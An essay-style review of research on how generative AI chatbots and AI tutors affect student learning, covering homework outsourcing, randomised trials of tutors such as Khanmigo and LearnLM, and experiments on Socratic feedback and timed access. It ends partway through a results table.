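The county's students also take entrance exams for senior high school and university, on which AI users scored about 7% lower on average. Strömberg and colleagues report much larger losses, 24% for senior high school and 18% for university, but only among the few students who had used AI for two years or more. They think the larger losses take time to appear because the exams cover several years of work, most of which a recent adopter had done without AI. That explanation is sensible, but they compared early adopters with late ones at the same exam instead of following the same students over time, and the two groups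 may have differed in other ways. For example, strong students tended to start two or three months earlier than weak ones and also lost more in the monthly exams.

Something else may have changed when students started using AI, and the design could mistake its effect for that of AI. A student who loses interest in school in March might begin handing homework to a chatbot that month, and would have done worse in the next exams anyway. Strömberg and colleagues answer this objection fairly well. If slumps of this size were common, they should also appear among students who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone was. Only five such students saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Students who went on to use AI also had very similar scores beforehand to those who never used it. Students may have misremembered when they started, but this would be more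 likely to blur the timing of the loss than to create one. The loss was no smaller in county-wide exams, which individual teachers could not make easier for their own classes.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the finding that exam scores fell because of AI. The size of the fall is harder to explain. Strömberg and colleagues note that the 20% fall is close to the 17% in Turkey, but the spread of scores was quite different, and the Chinese loss amounts to 1.4 SD. That figure is high partly because averaging across subjects narrows the spread, but the loss in maths alone was 0.84 SD, more than four times the Turkish loss. Six months of copying may well do more harm than one session. Yet the homework time that students saved was only 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. Either homework is extraordinarily valuable, or students were also using AI to do other schoolwork (which the researchers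 think likely), or some of the loss has another cause.

Whatever its exact size, the loss was greatest among students who appeared to be outsourcing their homework. Strömberg and colleagues counted students as outsourcing if they finished in less than 50 minutes, faster than any student without AI. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users did so. These students got high homework marks and very low exam marks. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time, although their better homework marks suggest that they were using AI for it. The loss was also larger among students who reported using AI more, at 30% for those who used it for five hours or more a week, compared with 5% for those who used it for up to an hour.

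Outsourcing also makes homework marks misleading. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks tended to do worse in exams, so a teacher who used homework to identify struggling students would have picked the wrong ones.

The loss has shrunk over time. Five months after starting to use AI, students were about 25% behind in early 2023 and 16% behind in June 2025. The researchers found the same reduction in the loss among only those who had started in October 2022, so a change in who was using AI does not explain it. Students or teachers may have been learning to use AI better.

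### Students who learned more

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use any AI and had ChatGPT open on their computers. The others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took another test with new questions and wrote a second essay.

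Students without access to ChatGPT averaged 56% on the first test and about 50% a week later. Students with access scored 6.7 and 5.1 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 SD each time. Only about two-thirds of them used ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The second essays by students with access, which they wrote without AI, were also clearer and more relevant, although the improvement in overall quality could have been due to chance.

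Students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a third of those students' gain. The later test is therefore better evidence, as well as a harder standard to meet.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. About half of those who used ChatGPT used it mainly to explain things, while a third had it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI, but their second essays were no better. Their test gain fell from 0.33 to 0.19 SD, which could be chance, while the gain of those who had asked for explanations fell from 0.44 to 0.29 SD. Each group had at most a few dozen students, so the difference between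 0.19 and 0.29 means very little, and the loss of the essay advantage is more striking.

If students are likely to ask for help too early, one remedy is to make them study alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some students had only the text, some could also use a chatbot from the start, and the rest could use it only after ten minutes of compulsory reading. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on the text for its answers. All the students then took a test without the text or the AI, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

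Students who had the chatbot throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the text, and 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read before using it, although Fischer and colleagues had predicted that compulsory reading would help. The gap between immediate and delayed access is not conclusive, since chance would produce one this large about 7% of the time if the timing made no difference. But the students' behavior makes a benefit from immediate access plausible. Those with immediate access read for almost six minutes before asking anything, then asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. By then they may have been stuck on something for several minutes, whereas the others could ask about a sentence while they were still reading it.

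The advantage over the textbook alone may partly reflect how dull the alternative was. Students with only the text had to read the same seven pages for 25 minutes and couldn't take notes or highlight anything. Not everyone seems to have benefited. The gain was clear among students who said they rarely put off important work, but uncertain among those who said they often did. The experiment also doesn't settle the older argument about letting learners struggle, because reading a text is quite different from attempting a problem.

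A larger experiment, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), found no average effect. Its 572 students studied a new topic with web browsing only, with AI, or with AI and some guidance, then took an exam without AI. The plan for the experiment, *AI in the Classroom* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2024), predicted that the result would depend on whether students used AI to replace their own effort or to add to it. The average seems to combine both uses. Women with high grades gained the most from guided AI, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. Those who pasted the practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them but did worse in the exam.

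### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the students were doing when they had the AI.

| Study | What students used AI for | Test without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice after a lesson | Similar problems, same session | −0.2 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | Practice | Similar problems, minutes later | −0.2 SD |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Homework | Monthly exams, after six months | −0.84 SD in maths |
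| Contractor and Reyes | Learning a new topic and writing an essay | Questions on the topic, a week later | +0.27 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, immediate access | Studying a textbook | Questions on the text, same session | +0.34 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | Studying a new topic | Exam on the topic | None on average |

Students did worse when AI could do their practice for them, and mostly did better when they used it to learn something new. An explanation of how CRISPR cuts DNA may well contain what the test will ask about. But a student who asks for the equation of a line through (−2, 3) gets 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, while the exam will ask for a different line, and the student has missed the practice of working it out. This could also explain why students who let ChatGPT write their essays still did well on the first knowledge test, since its text was about the topic they had to learn. It is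 also consistent with Franco and colleagues finding no average effect in their experiment, where students may have gained from explanations and lost from doing fewer practice questions.

Recalling facts is a form of practice too, and a student who copies them from a chatbot doesn't have to recall anything. This is consistent with the Chinese losses being largest in social sciences such as politics and geography, even though a chatbot's answers there presumably contain facts that could come up in an exam. The more serious difficulty is that the studies also differ in their participants and settings. The clear gains came from university students in supervised rooms, and most of the losses came from teenagers or from people working online.

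Rewards explain some of the pattern. Students in Turkey earned marks for correct practice answers however they got them, while students in Berlin were paid only for what they could answer after the study period. Liu and colleagues' participants had no financial reason to do well at any point. But rewarding the final test can't be enough to prevent harm, since the Turkish exam also counted towards grades and few teenagers face higher stakes than a Chinese entrance exam. Students who want to do well will change how they practise only if they notice it isn't working. In Turkey, students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done better in the exam when they had not.

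The time students spend studying also matters, but short experiments tend to hide its effect. Contractor and Reyes kept students in the room for an hour, so those who saved time on writing had little to do but read. They warn that their result is about learning per minute, and that students who use AI to finish early could still learn less overall. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor allowed AI in one section of a course but not in another, found similar exam scores in both, and summed up the result as students having done "the same for less". With only 57 students, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Less study time can't explain the Turkish result, because all the classes had sessions of the same length.

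The timing of the test does not explain why there were gains in some cases and losses in others, since both appeared in same-day tests and the Middlebury gain was still there a week later. It is unclear whether the kind of test explains it. The gains were mostly on multiple-choice questions and the losses on problems that students had to solve, which might suggest that AI helps people recognise facts but not use them. But the Middlebury students also wrote somewhat better essays a week later. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that neither the length of the intervention, the type of task nor the way researchers measured learning made a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence against all of these explanations, including the one about practice, because a meta-analysis that sorts varied studies into broad categories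 can easily miss a real difference.

The most consistent finding is that students who hand the task to the AI do worse without it than students who use it in other ways. This appears among Chinese teenagers, online participants and, less clearly, university students. But in each case the students chose how to use the AI, and those who chose to copy may have been less interested or more tired to begin with. To measure the effect of copying itself, researchers would have to randomly assign students to a chatbot that gives answers or an equally accurate one that doesn't. The Turkish experiment came closest. Its hint-giving version removed the loss, but it was also much more accurate because its instructions included the correct solutions.

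## Do AI tutors that coach instead of answering produce lasting learning?

The hint-giving chatbot in Turkey left students no better at maths than a textbook did, but they used it for only four sessions. Developers have since put much more work into AI tutors that coach by asking questions and giving hints, leaving the answer to the student. Researchers have also tested AI tutors for a semester or longer, and the results range from a loss of about a third of a standard deviation to a gain of about the same size.

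### One physics lesson at Harvard

The most encouraging early result came from a physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor they had built for the course with an active-learning class, where students work on problems and discuss them instead of just listening. This is a demanding comparison because active learning usually works better than lectures.

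*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* describes an experiment in which one group of students had an AI lesson at home in the first week while another group had a lesson in class. The groups swapped in the second week. Every student tried both methods, so having better students in one group could not by itself explain a better result for the AI tutor. On a test straight after the lesson, students had gained roughly twice as much with the AI tutor as in class, according to a summary in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

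That leaves open how much students remembered later, and one lesson is too short a time to get bored with a tutor. Students could not easily ignore it either, because the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, as The Hechinger Report points out. The Hechinger Report also questions whether even highly motivated Harvard students would use the tutor regularly on their own. The tutor was teaching new material, the task on which AI had helped most in the experiments with general-purpose chatbots. The trial is good evidence that an AI lesson can teach well when students do it.

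### Coaching with a teacher's approval

LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of it with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. For seven weeks, the students worked through short maths units on the website of Eedi, an education company, as part of their normal lessons.

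When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, help appeared automatically. For 91 students, this was always a pre-written hint about the likely misconception. The other 74 got a text chat with a tutor. The software randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor checked.

LearnLM's instructions called for Socratic tutoring, leading the student to the answer through questions instead of stating it. They also included the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model did not have to diagnose the error itself. Tutors sent 76.4% of its drafts unedited or with only one or two characters changed, usually an emoji. They found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

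| After a wrong answer | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students had just discussed the question they were retrying, so the first row is weak evidence of learning. The second row is a better test of transfer because the next unit covered a new topic. There, students answered correctly 5.5 percentage points more often after chatting with LearnLM than after chatting with a human tutor. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so human tutors may have been slightly better. The analysis gave a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was better than human tutors and near certainty that it was better than the pre-written hints.

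A qualified teacher checked every message in the trial, so the results cannot establish that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* takes them as a sign that it can. Tutors edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, most often to change the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, and tutors overrode it when they saw students getting frustrated. Without the tutors, some students would probably have stopped replying.

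It is also unclear whether the advantage lasted. Students in the chat group switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one session to the next, so the researchers could measure only what happened soon after each session. Eedi itself has said the trial is not definitive proof.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Khan Academy, a website with free lessons and exercises, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Like LearnLM, Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. But in the version most schools used, students had to start the conversation themselves.

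Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy with its chatbot, Khanmigo, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The schools already ran daily maths sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students who had fallen behind. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual work, which in 14 schools included other practice software without a chatbot.

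Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per year in maths, averaged over the two years. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second. These figures include students who had caught up and left the sessions. For students who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants readers to focus on that larger figure. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what a participating student gained in the better year, but it measures the effect of the whole programme, which was mostly maths exercises. The test may also have favoured Khan Academy, which uses students' earlier scores on the same test to choose their exercises. Results from the separate state exam were not yet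 available.

The Tennessee students' scores give no sign that Khanmigo added to the benefit of practising on Khan Academy. An earlier, non-randomised study of the site without Khanmigo estimated that each hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in classrooms that used the time most productively. The Tennessee students practised for about 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, which is about how much they rose. The trial can't rule out a benefit from Khanmigo, because no group used Khan Academy without it.

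Most students gave Khanmigo little chance to help. In the second year, 96% of them messaged it at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (A session here means the time spent on one exercise.) The messages were mostly brief:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
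| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort message, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

A Socratic tutor asks questions that call for bare answers, so these aren't necessarily a bad sign. The bigger problem is that students seldom began a conversation. They had free access, time set aside for practice and a teacher in the room, so the tutor was easy to reach. But asking for help takes effort now, and the benefit may not come until much later. One student, in the researchers' paraphrase, demanded the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again. That reasoning makes sense for a student who cares only about the score.

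In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in during practice, but the redesign came too late for the trial.

Researchers who tested an AI literacy tutor in elementary schools could not tell whether it works, because children used it for only a few minutes a week. Children used it more when human tutors encouraged them, but their reading scores did not improve. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

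### The university where grades fell

A trial at the University of Maryland had a much worse result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which included 30 instructors and 2,379 students in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose half the instructors to add an AI study assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

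In a comparison of sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

This study barely tested coaching, though. Instructors could switch the assistant to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had it on at the end of term, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*. The rest kept the default setting, which answered directly. Almost three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

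Bartanen, an education professor, has a more serious objection, which is that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the loss had come entirely from users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access but never used the tool. So if the assistant lowered grades, it must have done so mainly by changing something else about the courses.

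The assistant may have crowded out other teaching or study. Instructors who had it may have set fewer online activities or let it answer questions they would otherwise have discussed with students. Students who used it were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Such displacement could also affect students who never opened the tool, and would fit the large fall in participation.

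Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers randomised instructors, so the effective sample for comparing the two groups is closer to 30 than to 2,379. Grades make this problem worse because they depend on how strictly each instructor marks. If the AI group happened to have a few strict markers, its grades would be lower even if its students had learned just as much. Participation also depends partly on the instructor, since students can only take the online quizzes their instructor sets.

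The estimate from all 30 instructors, a loss of 0.29 SD, is less certain than the headline figure of 0.37, because chance would produce a difference that large more than 5% of the time. The October 2026 abstract of *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* gives only the headline figure. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings on the low use alone. That may go too far, because participation fell by a similar amount in the full sample and something about those courses probably differed. But the trial provides almost no evidence about how well the assistant taught.

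Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a more hopeful study the same month. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the study, which covered 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose schools introduced an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Teachers assigned the problems, and the tutor helped by text, by speech and on a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

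The students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so motivation may explain the difference. Half of them reached two problems a week, which is unusually high for educational software. Liu thinks students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, but teachers also decided what students had to do, which may have mattered more. Even so, only 6% of the students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

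### When instructors build the tutor into the course

A larger university trial avoided several of the problems at Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who had worked on the Turkish experiment.

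Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class. Many built tutors for exam practice or coaching agents that asked Socratic questions, while others had students interview simulated managers or clients. Most of the tools made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before giving the answer. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term.

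Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes with the AI tools than in classes still waiting for them (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). All the exams in this comparison were supervised, so students had to answer without AI. The researchers measured each class's change from earlier terms under the same instructor, so a consistently strict marker could not skew the result, as one might have at Maryland. Li and colleagues found no clear change in engagement, and so no sign that the tools displaced other work.

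The researchers credit the gain to letting instructors design tools for their own students. This is plausible, but no group received a standard tool for comparison. The instructors had volunteered, attended regular meetings about teaching with AI, and may have taught with more enthusiasm while trying out their own ideas. The trial was also too small to tell which tools worked, so the gain could have come from the coaching agents alone or the simulated clients alone.

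Results from other recent trials are mixed. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students who revised for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16, with the AI tutor Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual. But 31% of those who took the first test did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the usual-revision group, so the difference may partly reflect who stayed. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports no significant effect of an AI tutor in a university marketing course. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

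### What coaching tutors achieve in ordinary use

The trials differ a great deal in how much students used the AI.

| Study | Compared with | Use of the AI | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | One supervised lesson | Straight after the lesson | Gains about doubled |
| LearnLM Team | Human tutor without AI | Automatic chats after mistakes, for seven weeks | First question of the next unit | +5.5 percentage points, uncertain |
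| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial maths | Messages in 17% of exercise sessions with a mistake | Standardised maths test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Same or similar courses without the AI | 15% of students ever used it | Final grades | −0.37 SD in the same courses, −0.29 SD overall |
| Goblins, in Barshay | Similar students who used it less or not at all | At least two problems a week | End-of-year maths test | +0.11 SD, not randomised |
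| Li and colleagues | Classes that started a term later | Part of the course, but use varied | Supervised exams | +0.32 SD |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | Usual revision | GCSE revision with Medly | Science test | +0.33 SD, with many dropouts |

When researchers give a whole class access to a tutor, they measure the effect of offering it, which may be quite different from the effect of using it:

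effect of offering = (share of students who use it × average effect on those students) + average effect of other changes to the course

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.3 SD but only 15% of the class uses it. The class average rises by 0.045 SD, which most trials are too small to detect. If the instructor also drops a weekly quiz because students now have a tutor, and this lowers everyone's scores by 0.1 SD, the class average falls by 0.055 SD overall. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that the tutor taught badly, although everyone who used it learned from it.

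In Tennessee, students mostly ignored the tutor. At Maryland, displacement is a better explanation than bad teaching, if the assistant really caused grades to fall. None of these trials showed that a coaching tutor teaches badly, because none found that students who worked with one learned less than they would have otherwise. When students did work with a coaching tutor, because the lesson was supervised or the chat started automatically, they did about as well as with good human teaching, or better, but they were tested soon after the help.

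Oreopoulos and Low describe a small experiment that comes closer to measuring lasting learning from the coaching itself. In one class in the same Tennessee district, they and their colleagues randomised whether students could use an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Students who had the tutor's help were more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the tutor's effect was positive but small, and too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

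Schools that only add a coaching tutor to their practice software should therefore expect little from the tutor itself. The whole Khan Academy programme in Tennessee, including the exercises, raised scores by less than 0.1 SD a year, compared with about 0.3 SD for a typical human tutoring programme. It cost about $15 per student per year instead of several thousand dollars. Li and colleagues' result suggests that larger gains are possible when instructors make the AI part of the course, and that these gains can show up in exams taken without the AI.

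## Which tutoring methods make an AI tutor effective?

The 19-university trial could not show which of its AI tools had raised exam scores. To find out, researchers have to give similar learners the same problems and change only how the tutor responds. Several groups did this in 2026, but most tested learners only on the same day.

### Explaining a mistake or having the learner fix it

A language model can read a wrong answer and explain what is wrong with it, which older software could do only for mistakes its developers had foreseen. It can also hold a conversation in which the learner works out the correction. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, compared these two uses. They recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write an equation for a fenced field beside a river, and gave them three practice problems about other fences. Everyone had to submit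 an answer to each problem before getting one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers assigned at random:

- the correct equation;
- the correct equation with a pre-written explanation and a diagram;
- all of that, plus two or three sentences from a language model about the person's own error;
- a chat with a Socratic tutor, which knew the correct equation but had instructions to withhold it.

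In the first problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which would be right if a whole side needed no fence. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant replied 2x + 2y = 500. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant subtracted a whole x again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

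Although a written explanation could have made the same point in one sentence, the chat showed that this participant could already work out a perimeter and was confused only about the gate, which was not clear from the first answer. The participant also had to write the corrected equation, whereas people in the other groups only read theirs.

Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) in the chat. If someone was still stuck after six replies, the tutor gave the answer. Everyone then took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as one about a yard with two gates. Another was like the river problem they had failed at the start, and a challenge question combined several features.

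| Feedback during practice | Harder versions of practice problems | Fence with a missing side | Challenge question | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Pre-written explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own error added | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic chat | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

On the harder versions, the Socratic group scored 9 points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. If the chat made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large 4.8% of the time (p = .048). The Socratic group showed no detectable gain on the other two kinds of question.

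Asher and colleagues had predicted in writing that Socratic tutoring would not improve learning, so they are very unlikely to have been looking for this result. It is still fragile, because the p-value is just under the usual 5% limit and this was one of three test scores that could have shown a gain. The chat also looks better because the group with personalised explanations scored low. Compared with the pre-written explanation alone, the chat's advantage is 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance with about 100 people in each group.

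The extra time could also explain the gain. In six more minutes, the other groups could have done two or three more practice problems, which might have raised their scores just as much. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the chat would still be better for people with large gaps in their knowledge if everyone practised for the same amount of time. Nobody has tested that prediction. Participants also took the test within minutes of practising, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.

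The more surprising result is that explaining each person's own error did not detectably improve scores, since such personalised explanations seem to be just what a language model adds to teaching. Perhaps participants could see what was wrong once they had the correct equation next to their own. If so, an explanation might help more with a long proof or an essay, where learners can't easily compare their work with a correct version. Participants still rated explanations as more helpful than the bare answer, so user ratings are a poor guide to which feedback works.

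It is unclear which part of the Socratic chat mattered. It gave people another try, split the problem into smaller questions, and used an encouraging tone. A simple program could offer another try without AI, and Asher and colleagues suggest testing that.

### Help after mistakes, tested a week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested help after mistakes in ordinary classrooms. This experiment, the Tennessee one mentioned in the previous section, lasted only one class period of about 50 minutes but included more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. The students used NUMI, a program with short maths videos and exercises.

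Half of the students, chosen at random, had an AI tutor in the program. When they made a mistake, the tutor took them through the solution step by step, while students without the tutor saw a worked solution. Students with the tutor could also sometimes ask for help getting started, and it offered two possible first steps to choose between.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the students, with and without AI, to a mastery rule that required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The rule was meant to give students a reason to learn from the tutor, because someone who only wanted the answer would be stuck again on the next question.

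Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, and increased the time they spent on it by almost seven minutes. But it did not improve their scores on a test a week later, so a short run of correct answers is weak evidence of lasting learning. Some students may have reached three in a row by luck or after seeing many similar questions, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it.

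Among students who had to follow the rule, those with AI recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. They were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. Some of this improvement reflects help from the AI, since they could also ask for a hint on the next question.

Students took a test without AI a week later. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of those who had practised with both AI and the rule answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. This difference could be due to chance (p = .065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group simply had better students.

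A gain of 3 points sounds tiny, but the whole practice session did not achieve much more. Among students with neither AI nor the rule, practice was worth about 4 points on the same exercise. A more serious problem appears when all four groups are compared on both of the questions they had practised for:

| Correct a week later | Free to move on | Three in a row required |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 39% | 37% |
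| With AI | 37% | 39% |

This pattern fits the idea that AI help works better when students have a reason to use it. But students with both the AI and the rule did no better than students with neither, so the AI may only have made up for a small loss caused by the rule. Students with both also worked slowly through the first exercise, and many had little or no time left for the second.

Another experiment tested whether a tutor should step in without waiting for a question. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper under a phone camera. One group's tutor watched the page and stepped in when it saw an important error or the learner was stuck on a step. The second group's tutor looked at the page only when the learner wrote to it, and the third group's could not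 see the page. Average scores on a nine-question test taken without AI rose from 3.3 to 4.6. There was no detectable difference between the groups, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a point.

These adults didn't much need a tutor that spoke first, because they asked for plenty of help. Each group averaged more than 15 replies per person to requests for help. Offering help unasked probably matters more for students like those in the Khanmigo trial, who rarely wrote to their tutor after making a mistake. Still, six adults in the group with the watching tutor never asked for help, and the tutor helped five of them anyway.

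### Trying before asking

The fence experiment can't show whether trying first matters, because everyone in it had to try each problem before getting feedback. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) varied when students could use a chatbot. The researchers asked 105 university students in Barcelona to read three short texts about social media and answer multiple-choice questions on them. Some students could use the chatbot throughout, some never could, and the rest could use it once a program unlocked it. The researchers had trained this program to favour students who had already tried and failed.

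Later in the same session, students took a test without AI. Those with timed access averaged 5.1 out of 8, compared with 4.0 for those with constant access, a difference of 0.59 SD. Students who never had the chatbot averaged 5.3.

Timed access avoided the harm of constant access but was no better than having no AI. It may have avoided that harm simply because students used the chatbot less. Students with timed access sent an average of 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 for those with constant access, and 43% of the timed-access group never used the chatbot. The researchers also assigned each of the nine workshop sessions a single kind of access, so differences between sessions could explain part of the result.

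In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, making students read first did not help, but those students were studying a textbook and had no exercises to hand over to the AI. The Barcelona students had questions they could paste into the chatbot, and the experimenter had told them they could. Making learners try first is therefore more likely to help when they have an exercise to try.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once the AI was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked. This was a correlation, and weaker solvers may have both asked more and reasoned less.

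### Raising and withdrawing help in a conversation

A tutor that follows the contingency rule has to recognise when the learner has succeeded. This is harder in a chat than in algebra software, because the learner may ignore the tutor's question, paste in a program, or ask about something else. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tutor for beginning Python programmers that tries to handle such replies.

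The researchers first list the decisions that each program depends on. One task is to calculate bus fares, with a surcharge for travel before 9 am or from 5 pm onwards, so the learner has to decide what to charge someone who boards at exactly 9:00. If the learner asks for help with this, or asks the tutor to write the program, the tutor gives up to four levels of help. The examples here are illustrations:

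1. It names the decision and points to where the answer is. ("What happens at exactly 9:00? Look at the rule for peak travel.")
2. It asks again with a specific hint. ("Does 'before 9 am' include 9:00?")
3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind, such as whether a ten-year-old gets a discount for children under ten, and asks the learner to apply the same reasoning to the bus fare.
4. It makes this one decision itself, explains why, and leaves the remaining decisions to the learner.

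After each message from the learner, the tutor checks whether the learner has used the help. It first looks for patterns of words or code that the researchers have linked to using or not using the help. If these are inconclusive, the language model gives a one-word judgement. If that is also unclear, the tutor counts a long enough message as progress. When the tutor decides that the learner has used the help, it goes back to level 1. Otherwise it moves up a level the next time the learner needs help. QUADRATIC, the algebra program described earlier, goes down only one level after a success.

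In the evaluation, 131 adults did three programming tasks, each with a different tutor. One was the tutor just described, another answered whatever they asked, and the third only asked questions.

| Average per task | Adjusts its help | Answers on request | Only asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort reported by learners (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration reported by learners (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
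| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 48% | 24% | 9% |

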